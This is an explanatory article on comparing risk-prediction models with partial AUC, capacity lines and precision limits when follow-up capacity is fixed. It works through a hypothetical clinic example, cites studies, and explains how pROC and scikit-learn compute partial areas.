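# Partial AUC and other operating-range measures for comparing risk-prediction models when follow-up is limited

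## Risk scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

A risk-prediction model uses information about a person to produce a score, and a higher score means that the person is more likely to have or develop some outcome. Hospitals use such scores to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, universities to decide which students an adviser should contact, and child-welfare agencies to screen hotline calls. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes all three settings. In each, staff can follow up only some of the people with scores, so the top of the ranking matters far more than the rest. Researchers nevertheless tend to compare models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which summarises the whole ranking. Partial AUC is one of several measures that cover only the part of the ranking that staff will act on.

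A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 people on its list each year and enough nurses to follow up 100 of them. To choose between Model A and Model B for ranking people by risk, the clinic runs both models on last year's 1,000 people, of whom 100 had the outcome and 900 did not.

### One threshold, one table

Someone who has the outcome, or will have it, is a positive, and everyone else is a negative. Prevalence is the share of positives among all the people scored, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The number of people the clinic can follow up in the period is its follow-up capacity, written k. A threshold is a cut-off on the score. The clinic flags everyone whose score lies above it, which simply means selecting them for follow-up. With k = 100 the natural threshold is the one that leaves exactly 100 people above it, and the flagged fraction q, the number flagged divided by the number scored, is then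 0.10. Model A gives these counts:

| Model A | Positives | Negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives who score above the threshold, here 40 of 100, or 0.40. Medical papers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives who score above the threshold, here 60 of 900, or about 0.067. Medical papers often give its complement, specificity, which is 0.933 here. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are positives, which is also 40 of 100. It equals the TPR in this example only because the number of people flagged happens to equal the number of positives.

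TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single column of the table, so changing the ratio of positives to negatives doesn't affect them, as long as the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. Precision depends on both columns, so it changes with the ratio. If the clinic had 9,900 negatives and the same 100 positives, with TPR and FPR unchanged, it would flag 40 positives and 660 negatives, and precision would fall from 40% to under 6%.

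At the threshold where 100 people score above it, Model B flags 30 positives and 70 negatives. Its TPR is 0.30 and its FPR is 70/900, about 0.078.

### From one threshold to the whole curve

The ROC curve plots the TPR (vertical axis) against the FPR (horizontal axis) for every threshold the clinic could have set, and anyone with a ranked list can draw it by hand. When the threshold is above the highest score, the clinic flags nobody, both rates are zero, and the curve starts at (0, 0). The threshold then moves down the list one person at a time. If that person is a positive, the TPR rises by 1/100 and the curve moves up; if a negative, the FPR rises by 1/900 and the curve moves right. After 1,000 steps, the clinic is flagging everyone and the curve has reached (1, 1). Where several people share a score, the threshold passes them all at once, and a straight line joins the points before and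 after.

A model whose scores carry no information flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so its curve stays close to the diagonal. A perfect model would rank all 100 positives ahead of everyone else, and its curve would go straight up the left edge and then along the top. Strict thresholds, which a clinic with few nurses would use, correspond to points at the lower left of the curve.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose both models give coarse scores. Model A sorts people into two bands and Model B into three, with no useful order within a band.

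| Model and band | People | Positives | Negatives | (FPR, TPR) once the clinic has flagged down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, top | 100 | 40 | 60 | (60/900, 0.40) |
| A, rest | 900 | 60 | 840 | (1, 1) |
| B, top | 100 | 30 | 70 | (70/900, 0.30) |
| B, middle | 280 | 50 | 230 | (300/900, 0.80) |
| B, rest | 620 | 20 | 600 | (1, 1) |

Each ROC curve starts at (0, 0) and runs in straight lines through the points in the last column. Model A's curve is steeper at first, but Model B's then rises above it.

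### What the area means

AUC is the area under the whole ROC curve. Write f for the false positive rate and TPR(f) for the height of the curve at that point:

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. For curves made of straight lines the integral is a sum of triangles and trapezoids:

Model A: ½ × 60/900 × 0.40 + 840/900 × 0.70 = 0.667

Model B: ½ × 70/900 × 0.30 + 230/900 × 0.55 + 600/900 × 0.90 = 0.752

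AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, crediting Green and Swets for the result and Bamber for the link to the Wilcoxon test, a standard test of whether one group's values tend to exceed another's. Their example used one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing every abnormal image with every normal one gives 2,958 pairs. Counting ties as half, the ratings ordered 2,642 of these pairs correctly. That proportion, 0.893, equals the area under the ROC curve formed by joining the points from the same ratings with straight lines.

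The clinic has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Under Model A, the 40 positives in the top band outrank all 840 negatives in the lower band, which makes 33,600 correct pairs. Another 2,400 pairs tie in the top band and 50,400 tie in the lower one, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The total is 60,000, and 60,000/90,000 is again 0.667. For Model B, the total is 67,700, or 0.752.

Some clinicians consider this interpretation irrelevant because patients do not arrive in pairs, one with the disease and one without. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* (Parodi, Verda and colleagues, 2022) reports this as one of the main criticisms of AUC. The area under the curve is also the curve's average height, because the horizontal axis has length 1. AUC is therefore the TPR averaged over every FPR from 0 to 1 or, as Metz (2006) puts it in *Receiver Operating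 Characteristic Analysis*, sensitivity averaged over all possible specificities.

### Thresholds that nobody will use

Every FPR has the same weight in that average, including FPRs that a clinic with 100 places cannot reach. Even if a model filled all 100 places with negatives, its FPR would be only 100/900, or about 0.11, yet FPRs above 0.11 make up eight-ninths of the average. Nearly all of each model's AUC comes from the part of the curve beyond the point where the clinic would stop flagging, which concerns people the nurses will never see. That part contributes 0.653 of Model A's AUC of 0.667 and 0.741 of Model B's 0.752.

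Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, objected that AUC summarises performance over regions of the plot "in which one would never operate". They had population screening in mind, where high false positive rates cost so much money that only low FPRs are of interest. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, restates AUC in terms of the fraction of people flagged, which is the quantity a capacity limit restricts. AUC equals one half plus the average of TPR minus FPR over all flagged fractions, from nobody to everybody. It therefore gives the same weight to performance when acting on the top 10% of the ranking as when acting on the top 20% or the top 90%.

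These limitations do not make AUC wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another abbreviation for AUC). They argue that it measures discrimination, meaning how well a model separates positives from negatives, and should not be expected to reflect the consequences of different errors as well. They agree that it "does not tell the full story", but they also object to partial AUC, which they say has no basis in decision analysis.

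Averaging over thresholds makes some sense when a planner has to pick a model before knowing the capacity, and so faces a mixture of possible thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) interprets AUC as reflecting such a mixture. However, the weights in the mixture come from the model's own distribution of scores, not from the planner's beliefs about staffing. The clinic is not in this position anyway, because it knows it can follow up 100 people.

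### Choosing between the two models

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.667 | 0.752 |
| Positives among the top 100 | 40 | 30 |

Model B has a clearly higher AUC, but Model A does better at the clinic's capacity. If next year resembles last year, a clinic that chose Model B for its AUC would do the same amount of follow-up work as with Model A but reach ten fewer positives.

With real models too, the one with the lower AUC can perform better at strict thresholds. Chan and colleagues used records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to compare a commercial sepsis score from the records company Epic, with an AUC of 0.826, with a model they had trained themselves, with an AUC of 0.806. They then simulated shifts in which one physician assistant covers 200 patients and can check only some of them. When the assistant could check between 10 and 30 patients, the model with the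 lower AUC led to 13.1% more sepsis cases identified on average, and 22.8% more at most. These percentages reflect more than how each model ranks patients, because the simulation gave each model its own best threshold and assumed that an alert raises the chance of a check from 10% to 60%. Still, the TPRs of the two models do cross, and the model with the lower AUC has the higher TPR at the strict thresholds needed on a busy shift.

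In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) calculated how many positives two models of flight delays, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, would catch for a team that sees a million cases a month, one in a hundred of them positive. With 5,000 reviews a month, the model with the higher AUC catches 562 positives and the other catches 603. With 20,000 reviews, the model with the higher AUC catches more, 1,351 against 1,287, and with 100,000 its lead grows to 3,714 against 3,462. The authors offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, partly because they selected and scored both models on the same data. The example shows how much the choice of model can depend on the number of reviews.

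The difference between 40 and 30 may not settle which model the clinic should take, though it looks decisive if 100 is a firm figure. The budget could grow, and a difference of ten people in one year's records could be partly luck.

Researchers in medical testing faced this difficulty decades ago, and one of their solutions was to measure the area under only part of the curve. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed this for comparisons in which only some false positive rates (FPRs) are of interest, with an example of CT head scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. Thompson and Zucchini (1989), in *On the statistical analysis of ROC curves*, introduced a partial area over any region the analyst specifies, for smooth curves based on normal distributions. McClish's example shows that the choice of region can change the conclusion. The two sets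 of readings differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%, as Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020) recount in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*.

For tests that must miss very few positives, Jiang, Metz and Nishikawa (1996), in *A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests*, restricted the TPR instead of the FPR. In their mammography example, a computer and a group of radiologists each tried to tell malignant growths from benign ones. The computer did significantly better over TPRs above 0.9 (p = 0.03), but the full AUCs did not differ significantly (p = 0.21).

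## Turning a fixed follow-up capacity into an operating range

Partial AUC needs limits, usually a lowest and a highest FPR, but clinics don't plan their work in FPRs. They plan in staff and appointments. Getting from one to the other takes four steps:

1. Count the people the model will score in one period. The clinic scores 1,000 a year.
2. Count the follow-up places in the same period. The clinic has 100, so q is 0.10.
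3. Estimate prevalence among the people the model will score, from recent records that use the same definition of the outcome and the same length of follow-up. For the clinic it is 10%.
4. Work out which combinations of TPR and FPR would fill the places.

Anyone with the ranked lists can find a single operating point by counting down to the hundredth name, without knowing the prevalence. Prevalence matters when the comparison uses a published ROC curve or a measure, such as partial AUC, whose limits are rates.

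The number of places equals the number of people to flag only if everyone flagged takes a place and nobody else does. In an example from Chan and colleagues, 60% of people ask for a service if flagged and 10% ask if not. With 100 people, the service has to flag 60 to fill 40 places, because 36 of those 60 will come and so will 4 of the other 40. The clinic's case is simpler because everyone it flags comes and nobody else does.

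### The capacity line

Everyone the clinic flags is either a positive or a negative. As a share of all the people scored, the flagged positives make up prevalence × TPR and the flagged negatives make up (1 − prevalence) × FPR. Therefore

q = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Write P for the number of positives and N for the number of negatives. Multiplying both sides by the number of people scored gives the same identity as a count of people:

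k = P × TPR + N × FPR

For the clinic this is 100 × TPR + 900 × FPR = 100, a straight line in the ROC plot with slope −N/P = −9. The line starts on the left edge at (0, 1), where all 100 places go to positives, and falls to (0.111, 0), where they all go to negatives. Points below the line leave places empty, and points above it require more places than the clinic has.

The capacity line falls as the FPR rises, while an ROC curve rises or stays flat, so each model's curve meets the line once. Model A's curve meets it at (0.067, 0.40) and Model B's at (0.078, 0.30). A random ranking would meet it at (0.10, 0.10).

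A limit on the FPR, by contrast, is a vertical line on the ROC plot, and it caps only the number of negatives flagged. At an FPR of 0.10, both models flag 90 negatives. Model A also flags about 42 positives and Model B about 34, for totals of 132 and 124. Both totals exceed the 100 follow-up places, and Model A exceeds them by more because its TPR is higher.

Comparing models at a shared FPR can also exaggerate the gap between them. At an FPR of 0.067, Model A has a TPR of 0.40 and Model B has a TPR of 0.26, but Model B has flagged only 86 people. Using the remaining 14 places raises its TPR to 0.30, which narrows the gap from 0.14 to 0.10. The models' ranking is more robust than the size of the gap. If one model finds more positives at capacity, it also has the higher TPR at every FPR between the two models' FPRs at capacity, because neither curve can fall.

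### When an FPR limit is close enough

Rearranging the identity gives the FPR at a fixed capacity:

FPR = (k − flagged positives) / N

A model can't flag more than P positives, so its FPR at capacity lies between (k − P)/N, or zero if there are more positives than places, and k/N. These limits are close together when positives are few compared with places. If only 5 of the clinic's 1,000 people were positives, any model that filled 100 places would have an FPR between 0.095 and 0.101, and a vertical line at 0.10 would serve nearly as well as the capacity line.

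This is why people often treat the two as interchangeable for rare outcomes, but rarity alone does not make them so. Suppose a service scores 100,000 people, 100 of whom are positive, and has 100 follow-up places. Its capacity line is almost vertical, with a slope of −999, yet the FPR at capacity can still be anything from 0 to 0.001, and the service would never operate outside that range. A model that finds 40 positives has an FPR of 0.0006 and one that finds 30 has an FPR of 0.0007, which is the same relative difference as between Models A and B.

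When the outcome is common, the difference is visible even on the full plot. If 300 of the clinic's 1,000 people were positive, a model with 80 positives among the 100 people selected for follow-up would have an FPR of 0.029, and one with 50 would have an FPR of 0.071.

### A minimum precision

Staff may also insist that enough of the people they follow up turn out to be positives. Hospital staff who receive too many false alarms can start to ignore all of them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2026), in *Partial VOROS*, add this requirement to the capacity limit. If α is the lowest acceptable precision, then

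P × TPR / (P × TPR + N × FPR) ≥ α

and solving for the TPR gives

TPR ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × (N / P) × FPR

The precision boundary is a straight line through the origin, and acceptable points lie on or above it. If the nurses will accept at most 2.5 false positives per true positive, then α = 1/3.5, or about 28.6%, and the slope is 9/2.5 = 3.6. The boundary crosses the capacity line at FPR = (1 − α)k/N and TPR = αk/P, which for the clinic is (0.079, 0.286).

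Both models meet the requirement at 100 places, with precisions of 40% and 30%. Precision falls further down the list, dropping below the minimum after about 113 people for Model B and about 152 for Model A. Adding nurses to follow up more people would therefore soon take precision below the minimum with either model.

Ratigan and colleagues call the points that satisfy both limits the feasible region. They assume that negatives outnumber positives and that the minimum precision is higher than the prevalence, since otherwise flagging people at random would meet that minimum. The region then has one of three shapes, depending on the capacity. The corners below are for the clinic's 100 positives and 900 negatives, with α at 28.6% and three capacities chosen for illustration.

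| Capacity | Shape | Corners, as (FPR, TPR) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below P (here 60) | Triangle | (0, 0), (0, 0.60), (0.048, 0.171) | Even a perfect ranking would miss some positives |
| From P up to P/α (here 200) | Quadrilateral | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.111, 1), (0.159, 0.571) | Either limit can stop a model first |
| P/α or more (here 400) | Right triangle | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.278, 1) | Only the precision limit matters |

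If the clinic had 400 places, even a model that found every positive would reach the precision limit after flagging 350 people, leaving 50 places empty. The clinic actually has 100 places, the same as its number of positives, so its region is a triangle with the perfect ranking at the top corner. The triangle covers about 4% of the ROC plot.

### Finding realistic limits

Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical-care physicians in South Korea for a realistic minimum precision, and report the physicians' median request as at least 28.5%. The survey, described in *Current status of the rapid response system and early warning score* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2022), instead asked how many false positives physicians would accept for each true positive. The median answer from the 116 respondents was 2.5, which works out at a precision of 28.6%; the 28.5% printed in the survey report is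 the response rate. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.5 to 3.0, or from 40% precision down to 25%. Fewer than half of the respondents used an early warning score at work, so some of this tolerance is hypothetical, and another hospital's staff could reasonably want a different precision.

The question may be easier to answer if it is asked in terms of the number needed to evaluate, which is the number of flagged people that staff must check to find one positive. This number equals one divided by the precision, so the median answer in the Korean survey corresponds to 3.5. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau and colleagues, 2015) recommends reporting sensitivity alongside measures of workload, including the number needed to evaluate and the rate of alerts.

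Capacity figures from the literature need more conversion. Ratigan and colleagues use an average of 11.8 patients per doctor in US intensive care, taken from *Intensivist physician-to-patient ratios and mortality in the intensive care unit* (Kahn, Yabes and colleagues, 2023), which covers 29 units in 10 hospitals. This caseload shows that one doctor could not answer alarms for every patient at once, but not how many alarms the doctor could answer in a shift, which each unit has to work out for itself.

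In their experiments on predicting deaths in hospital, Ratigan and colleagues used two pairs of limits. The lenient pair allowed the model to flag up to half of all patients at a precision of at least 15%, and the strict pair allowed it to flag up to a tenth at a precision of at least 50%. The gap between the pairs gives some idea of how much room for judgement there is in choosing limits.

### When capacity varies

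The clinic might have only 80 places in a year with long staff absences, or 150 if its budget grows. Each capacity has its own parallel line. The operating range is the band between the lines for 80 and 150 places, where the flagged fraction runs from 0.08 to 0.15. Model A's curve crosses this band between FPRs of 0.053 and 0.119, and Model B's between 0.062 and 0.123.

Partial AUC needs one pair of FPR limits for both models. It is better not to take the limits from these crossings, because the range would then depend on the models being compared. At 150 places, the upper limit could be 0.167, the FPR of a model that flags only negatives; 0.15, the FPR of a random ranking; or 0.119, the FPR of a model that just meets the 28.6% precision requirement. The last is the most useful if the clinic really would reject a model with lower precision. Capacity alone gives a lower limit of zero, because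 a perfect ranking could fill 80 places without flagging any negatives.

A clinic that already uses some other score can get a narrower range from that score's precision:

FPR = q × (1 − precision) / (1 − prevalence)

If the old score's precision is about 25% across the band, the FPR limits are 0.067 and 0.125. These limits are approximate for any new model, because a better model would flag the same number of people at a lower FPR. Stating the range as flagged fractions, and using a measure based on the number of people flagged, avoids the conversion to FPR.

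Capacities within the range should be weighted by how often they occur. Chan and colleagues describe capacity by a distribution of the ratio of places to people, so that common staffing levels count for more than rare ones. Suppose the clinic expects 100 places in nine years out of ten and 150 in the tenth. Model A finds 40 positives at 100 places and about 43 at 150, for a weighted average of 40.3. Model B finds 30 and about 39, for an average of 30.9. An unweighted average over everything from 100 to 150 would give far too much weight to capacities above 100, which the clinic expects only one year in ten. If capacity varies by season or shift, the same calculation works with each capacity weighted by the share of people who arrive under it.

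### Places per shift and places per year

A hundred places a year is two a week if the clinic opens for 50 weeks. If it scores 20 people each week and follows up the top two, it still flags 10% of them over the year, but not the 100 people with the year's highest scores. If four people have very high scores in the same week, two of them miss out, while in a week of low scores the places go to people who would not have made the annual list. The flagged fraction also changes with the number of arrivals. It is 0.14 in a week when 14 people arrive and 0.08 in a week when 26 do, even though the number of nurses is the same.

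*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* (Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel, 2021) simulates a fixed follow-up capacity using records of 19,331 surgical admissions in Los Angeles, 5% of which led to an emergency readmission within 30 days. The simulated clinician could see eight patients each working day, and chose those with the highest predicted risk among the patients who were available that day and not yet seen.

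When the clinician worked only on Mondays, a logistic regression model that used no laboratory results picked out 155 patients who were later readmitted. A standard readmission score called LACE picked out 91, although it had a slightly higher AUC (0.737 against 0.728). LACE requires the length of the hospital stay, which staff know only on the day of discharge, so on a Monday it could not pick out a patient who would go home on Tuesday. The regression model could score patients from the day their surgery ended. With five working days a week, the gap narrowed to 502 patients for the regression model and 456 for LACE.

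An ROC curve pooled across all admissions can't show this effect. If follow-up places are allocated by shift, evaluators should replay the records shift by shift, give each model only the information it would have had at the time, and select the top k among the people then available. The annual capacity line is a reasonable approximation when shifts are large, the numbers of patients and places are similar from shift to shift, and both models can score everyone in time.

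Some services must decide on each person as they arrive, before they can rank the whole shift, so they need a risk threshold set in advance. *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education* (2026) tested both ranking and a preset threshold on a system that predicts persistent failure by programming students. One analysis ranked all the test cases and took the top 5%, 10%, 20% and so on. The other set a threshold at the 80th percentile of predicted risk in earlier validation data, then applied it unchanged to the test cases in sequence. Ranking always selects the planned number of cases, but the 80th-percentile threshold flags about 20% only if the new cases resemble the old ones, and even then the number will vary from day to day. A service that uses a preset threshold therefore needs an operating range even if its staffing is stable.

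### Choosing the range in advance

Dodd and Pepe say that the interval for partial AUC should depend on the costs of false positives and the benefits of true positives in each setting, and that choosing it well requires advice from specialists in health services and economics. A follow-up capacity is a more concrete starting point, but it does not by itself resolve the decision-analytic objection of Van Calster and colleagues.

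The clinic should write the range down before anyone sees how the models perform. Someone who had already seen the ROC curves could choose a range that favours either model, and could probably justify it with a plausible staffing argument. The curves of Models A and B cross at an FPR of 0.159, where each model has flagged about 189 people. Model A finds more positives at every smaller capacity, but with 300 places Model B would find about 66 and Model A only 53.

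The best choice among real scores can also depend on the limits. Ratigan and colleagues re-analysed the published ROC curves of three hospital early warning scores, based on 362,926 patient stays. They used their partial VOROS, a measure that combines limits on precision and capacity with the costs of errors. NEWS2 did best when the required precision was high and capacity was low. When the required precision was lower but capacity was still low, the Rothman Index found more of the patients who deteriorated. The original NEWS did best once staff could respond to alerts for more than 5% of cases. None of these results is wrong, but a hospital that chose its limits after seeing them would in effect be choosing its score.

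The written plan should also record the expected numbers of positives and negatives, because the slopes of both lines depend on them. Ratigan and colleagues advise making the limits slightly stricter than necessary, since a model that only just meets them on one dataset may miss them on the next. In their tests on eICU, a database of intensive-care stays from many hospitals, they selected models that met a 50% precision requirement on one set of 19,267 stays. On a second set of the same size from the same source, precision was 44% in some cases. To allow for such differences, the clinic might plan for 95 places and keep five in reserve. If staffing changes after the results are in, the clinic can repeat the comparison with the new range, but it should also report the results for the original range.

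### When capacity is certain

If the clinic is sure of its 100 places, it doesn't need a range. It should compare the models where they meet the capacity line, where one finds 40 positives and the other finds 30. A partial AUC over FPRs from 0 to 0.079 would also include all the stricter thresholds, which would leave some of the places unfilled.

*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) derives a similar rule from theory. One of its examples is a fraud team that can review a fixed number of transactions. The best possible classifier under a fixed capacity has a single cut-off, so performance at other cut-offs doesn't matter. The classifier flags cases whose features are sufficiently more likely among positives than among negatives, and the capacity determines how much more likely they have to be.

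The clinic can still check neighbouring capacities. With 90 places, one model would find about 36 positives and the other about 27. With 110 places, they would find about 41 and 32, so a small error in the staffing figure would not change the choice.

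## Calculating partial AUC and choosing among its versions

If capacity may vary, the clinic needs a measure that covers several thresholds. Partial AUC covers them by taking the area under the ROC curve between two FPRs and leaving out the rest. For a lower limit f₁ and an upper limit f₂, Dodd and Pepe define it as

pAUC(f₁, f₂) = ∫ TPR(f) df, from f = f₁ to f = f₂

Full AUC is the same integral over FPRs from 0 to 1. A simple range for the clinic is 0 to 0.10, because a random ranking would fill the 100 places at an FPR of 0.10.

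Within this range each model's curve has two straight segments, so the area under it is a triangle plus a trapezoid. At an FPR of 0.10, Model A's TPR is 0.421 and Model B's is 0.343.

Model A: ½ × 0.0667 × 0.40 + 0.0333 × ½(0.40 + 0.421) = 0.0270

Model B: ½ × 0.0778 × 0.30 + 0.0222 × ½(0.30 + 0.343) = 0.0188

Raw partial areas are hard to interpret because even a perfect ranking would score only 0.10, the width of the range. Dividing the area by this width gives the average TPR in the range, which is 0.270 for Model A and 0.188 for Model B. A random ranking would average 0.05.

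Both averages are well below the TPRs of 0.40 and 0.30 at 100 places, because the range includes much stricter thresholds. A range can start above zero to exclude those thresholds. The averages are 0.419 and 0.333 over FPRs from 0.067 to 0.125, the limits derived earlier from an old score's precision.

### What the area means for pairs of people

Dodd and Pepe show that partial AUC, like full AUC, is a probability about pairs. It is the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative and that the negative's score lies in the band set by the FPR limits. For the range from 0 to 0.10, that band contains the highest-scoring 10% of negatives, or 90 of the clinic's 900, who are the negatives most likely to take places from positives. The chance of drawing one of those 90 equals the width of the range, so dividing partial AUC by the width gives the probability that a random positive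 outranks a random member of this group. That probability is the average TPR of 0.270.

Counting pairs gives the same answer if people with tied scores are ranked in random order. Under Model A, 60 of the 90 negatives are in the top band, and each has on average 20 of that band's 40 positives above it, which makes 1,200 correct pairs. The other 30 are at the start of the lower band and have about 41 positives above them on average, which adds 1,232. The total of 2,432 is 0.0270 of all 90,000 pairs, and 0.270 of the 9,000 pairs that involve these 90 negatives.

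Ties need more care here than with full AUC. Only 30 of the 840 negatives in Model A's lower band belong in the range. Counting each tie between those 30 and the band's 60 positives as half a correct pair would give 3,300 correct pairs and an area of 0.0367, which is more than a third too high. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines and cutting the last segment at the range's limit avoids this error.

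Some authors fix the limits as scores instead of FPRs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* defines a partial area between two thresholds. This suits the paper's focus on decisions at particular risk levels, but it makes raw areas hard to compare between models. Suppose 5% of negatives have predicted risks between 20% and 30% under one model, and 15% do under another. With the same average TPR, the second area would be three times the first because its FPR range is three times as wide.

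For smooth curves there is an exact formula. The usual smooth model, called binormal, assumes that some rescaling of the scores gives both groups normal distributions. Its curve is TPR(f) = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(f)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and a and b set the curve's height and shape. Researchers used to compute its partial area numerically, until Hillis and Metz (2012), in *An Analytic Expression for the Binormal Partial Area under the ROC Curve*, showed that

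pAUC(0, f₂) = F(a/√(1 + b²), Φ⁻¹(f₂); −b/√(1 + b²))

Here F(x, y; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below x and y respectively. For a range that starts above zero, the partial AUC is the area up to f₂ minus the area up to f₁.

### Standardising the area

McClish's standardisation puts partial AUC on a scale where a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, as with full AUC. It needs two reference areas. A random ranking has a TPR equal to its FPR, so its area is a trapezoid:

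min = ½(f₁ + f₂)(f₂ − f₁)

A perfect ranking has a TPR of 1 throughout, so its area is a rectangle:

max = f₂ − f₁

The fraction (pAUC − min)/(max − min) is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Adding 1 and halving moves these values to 0.5 and 1:

standardised pAUC = ½[1 + (pAUC − min)/(max − min)]

Over the whole curve, min is ½ and max is 1, and the formula returns the full AUC unchanged. For FPRs from 0 to 0.10, min is 0.005 and max is 0.10:

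Model A: ½[1 + (0.0270 − 0.005)/0.095] = 0.616

Model B: ½[1 + (0.0188 − 0.005)/0.095] = 0.573

If both models have the same FPR limits, the raw area, the average TPR and the standardised area always rank them the same way. The average TPR is the easiest of the three to explain to staff. The standardised area looks like an ordinary AUC, but its value of 0.616 is neither an average TPR nor the probability of ordering a pair correctly.

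An example in *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), which describes a package for the statistical language R, shows how different the raw and standardised areas can look. The researchers needed a highly specific test to identify patients who would do badly after a type of bleeding around the brain, so they restricted the FPR to 10% or less. The best predictor, a neurological grading scale called WFNS, had a raw area of 3.1% out of a possible 10%, which means it found an average of 31% of the patients with poor outcomes across that range. Its standardised area was 63.7%.

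The standardised partial AUC can also fall below 0.5, the score of a random ranking. Over FPRs from 0 to 0.10, the worst possible ranking, with a TPR of zero throughout, would score 0.474. *ROC curve partial area*, a manual page for the statistics program MedCalc, mistakenly gives 0.5 as the minimum. Carrington and colleagues point out that the value can even be negative, but only in ranges centred on an FPR above 0.5, well above the FPRs at which a clinic with few places would operate.

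### Values from different ranges

Standardised partial AUCs for real models aren't comparable across ranges, even though a random ranking has the same standardised value in every range, as does a perfect one. Ma, Bandos and colleagues (2013) proved in *On use of partial area under the ROC curve* that, for ROC curves of the shapes common in practice, the standardised value rises as the range widens.

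The reason is easy to see for a curve that starts at zero and gets steadily flatter, as both of the clinic's do. The fraction in McClish's formula is a weighted average, over the range, of

(TPR − f)/(1 − f) = 1 − (1 − TPR)/(1 − f)

The last term, (1 − TPR)/(1 − f), is the slope of the line from the curve to the top right corner of the plot. As f increases along a flattening curve, this slope falls or stays the same, so the whole expression rises or stays the same. Raising the upper limit therefore adds values at least as high as any already in the average.

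| FPR range | Average TPR, A | Average TPR, B | Standardised, A | Standardised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.096 | 0.564 | 0.537 |
| 0 to 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.188 | 0.616 | 0.573 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.362 | 0.315 | 0.646 | 0.619 |
| 0 to 0.30 | 0.414 | 0.422 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.752 | 0.667 | 0.752 |

Suppose one paper reported a standardised partial AUC of 0.616 for Model A over FPRs up to 0.10, and another reported 0.619 for Model B over FPRs up to 0.20. Model B would seem slightly better, although Model A is ahead in both ranges. A published partial AUC is hard to interpret without its limits, and a comparison has to use the same limits for every model.

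The choice of limits can also reverse a fair comparison, as it does here between 0.20 and 0.30.

### What common software returns

The same data can produce 0.0270 in one program and 0.616 in another, because their defaults differ.

| Software and setting for FPRs from 0 to 0.10 | What it returns | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| pROC, `partial.auc = c(1, 0.9)` | Raw area | 0.0270 | 0.0188 |
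| pROC, the same with `partial.auc.correct = TRUE` | Standardised area | 0.616 | 0.573 |
| scikit-learn, `max_fpr = 0.1` | Standardised area | 0.616 | 0.573 |

The current pROC manual, *Display and Analyze ROC Curves* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025), lists FALSE as the default for `partial.auc.correct`, as does the help page for an earlier version, *Compute the area under the ROC curve*. The package treats the limits as specificities unless the user chooses sensitivity, so an FPR range of 0 to 0.10 becomes 1 to 0.9. If the user asks for percentages, the limits are 100 and 90 and Model A's raw area appears as 2.70.

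When a curve's partial area is smaller than a random ranking's, pROC returns a missing value with a warning instead of the standardised area. This can distort uncertainty estimates from repeated resampling, because dropping the missing values removes only low results. The manual describes a setting, `allow.invalid.partial.auc.correct`, that returns the standardised area anyway.

In Python, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* returns the full AUC unless the user sets `max_fpr`, and then it returns the standardised area from zero up to that limit. The function has no setting for the raw area or for a lower limit above zero. To recover the raw area from a standardised value s, the analyst can reverse the formula:

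pAUC = min + (2s − 1)(max − min)

For a range such as 0.067 to 0.125, the analyst can do this for each limit and subtract the smaller area from the larger.

### Restricting the true positive rate

A test that sends people home without further checks has to miss very few positives. Its users first set a minimum TPR, then want to know how many negatives the test can correctly leave alone. The matching measure is the area to the right of the ROC curve between two TPRs, u₁ and u₂:

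∫ [1 − FPR(u)] du, from u = u₁ to u = u₂

FPR(u) is the false positive rate at which the model reaches a TPR of u. Dividing the area by the width of the TPR range gives the average specificity in that range. The area is also the probability that a random positive lies in the chosen band and outranks a random negative. For TPRs from 0.80 to 1, the band contains the lowest-scoring 20% of positives, which a test is most likely to miss.

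Jiang's partial area index is the average specificity over TPRs from a chosen value to 1. The 2024 ISIC contest for detecting skin cancer in photographs also used only the high-TPR range, 0.80 and above. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025), which describes a contest entry, justifies this restriction by the severe consequences of missing a malignant lesion.

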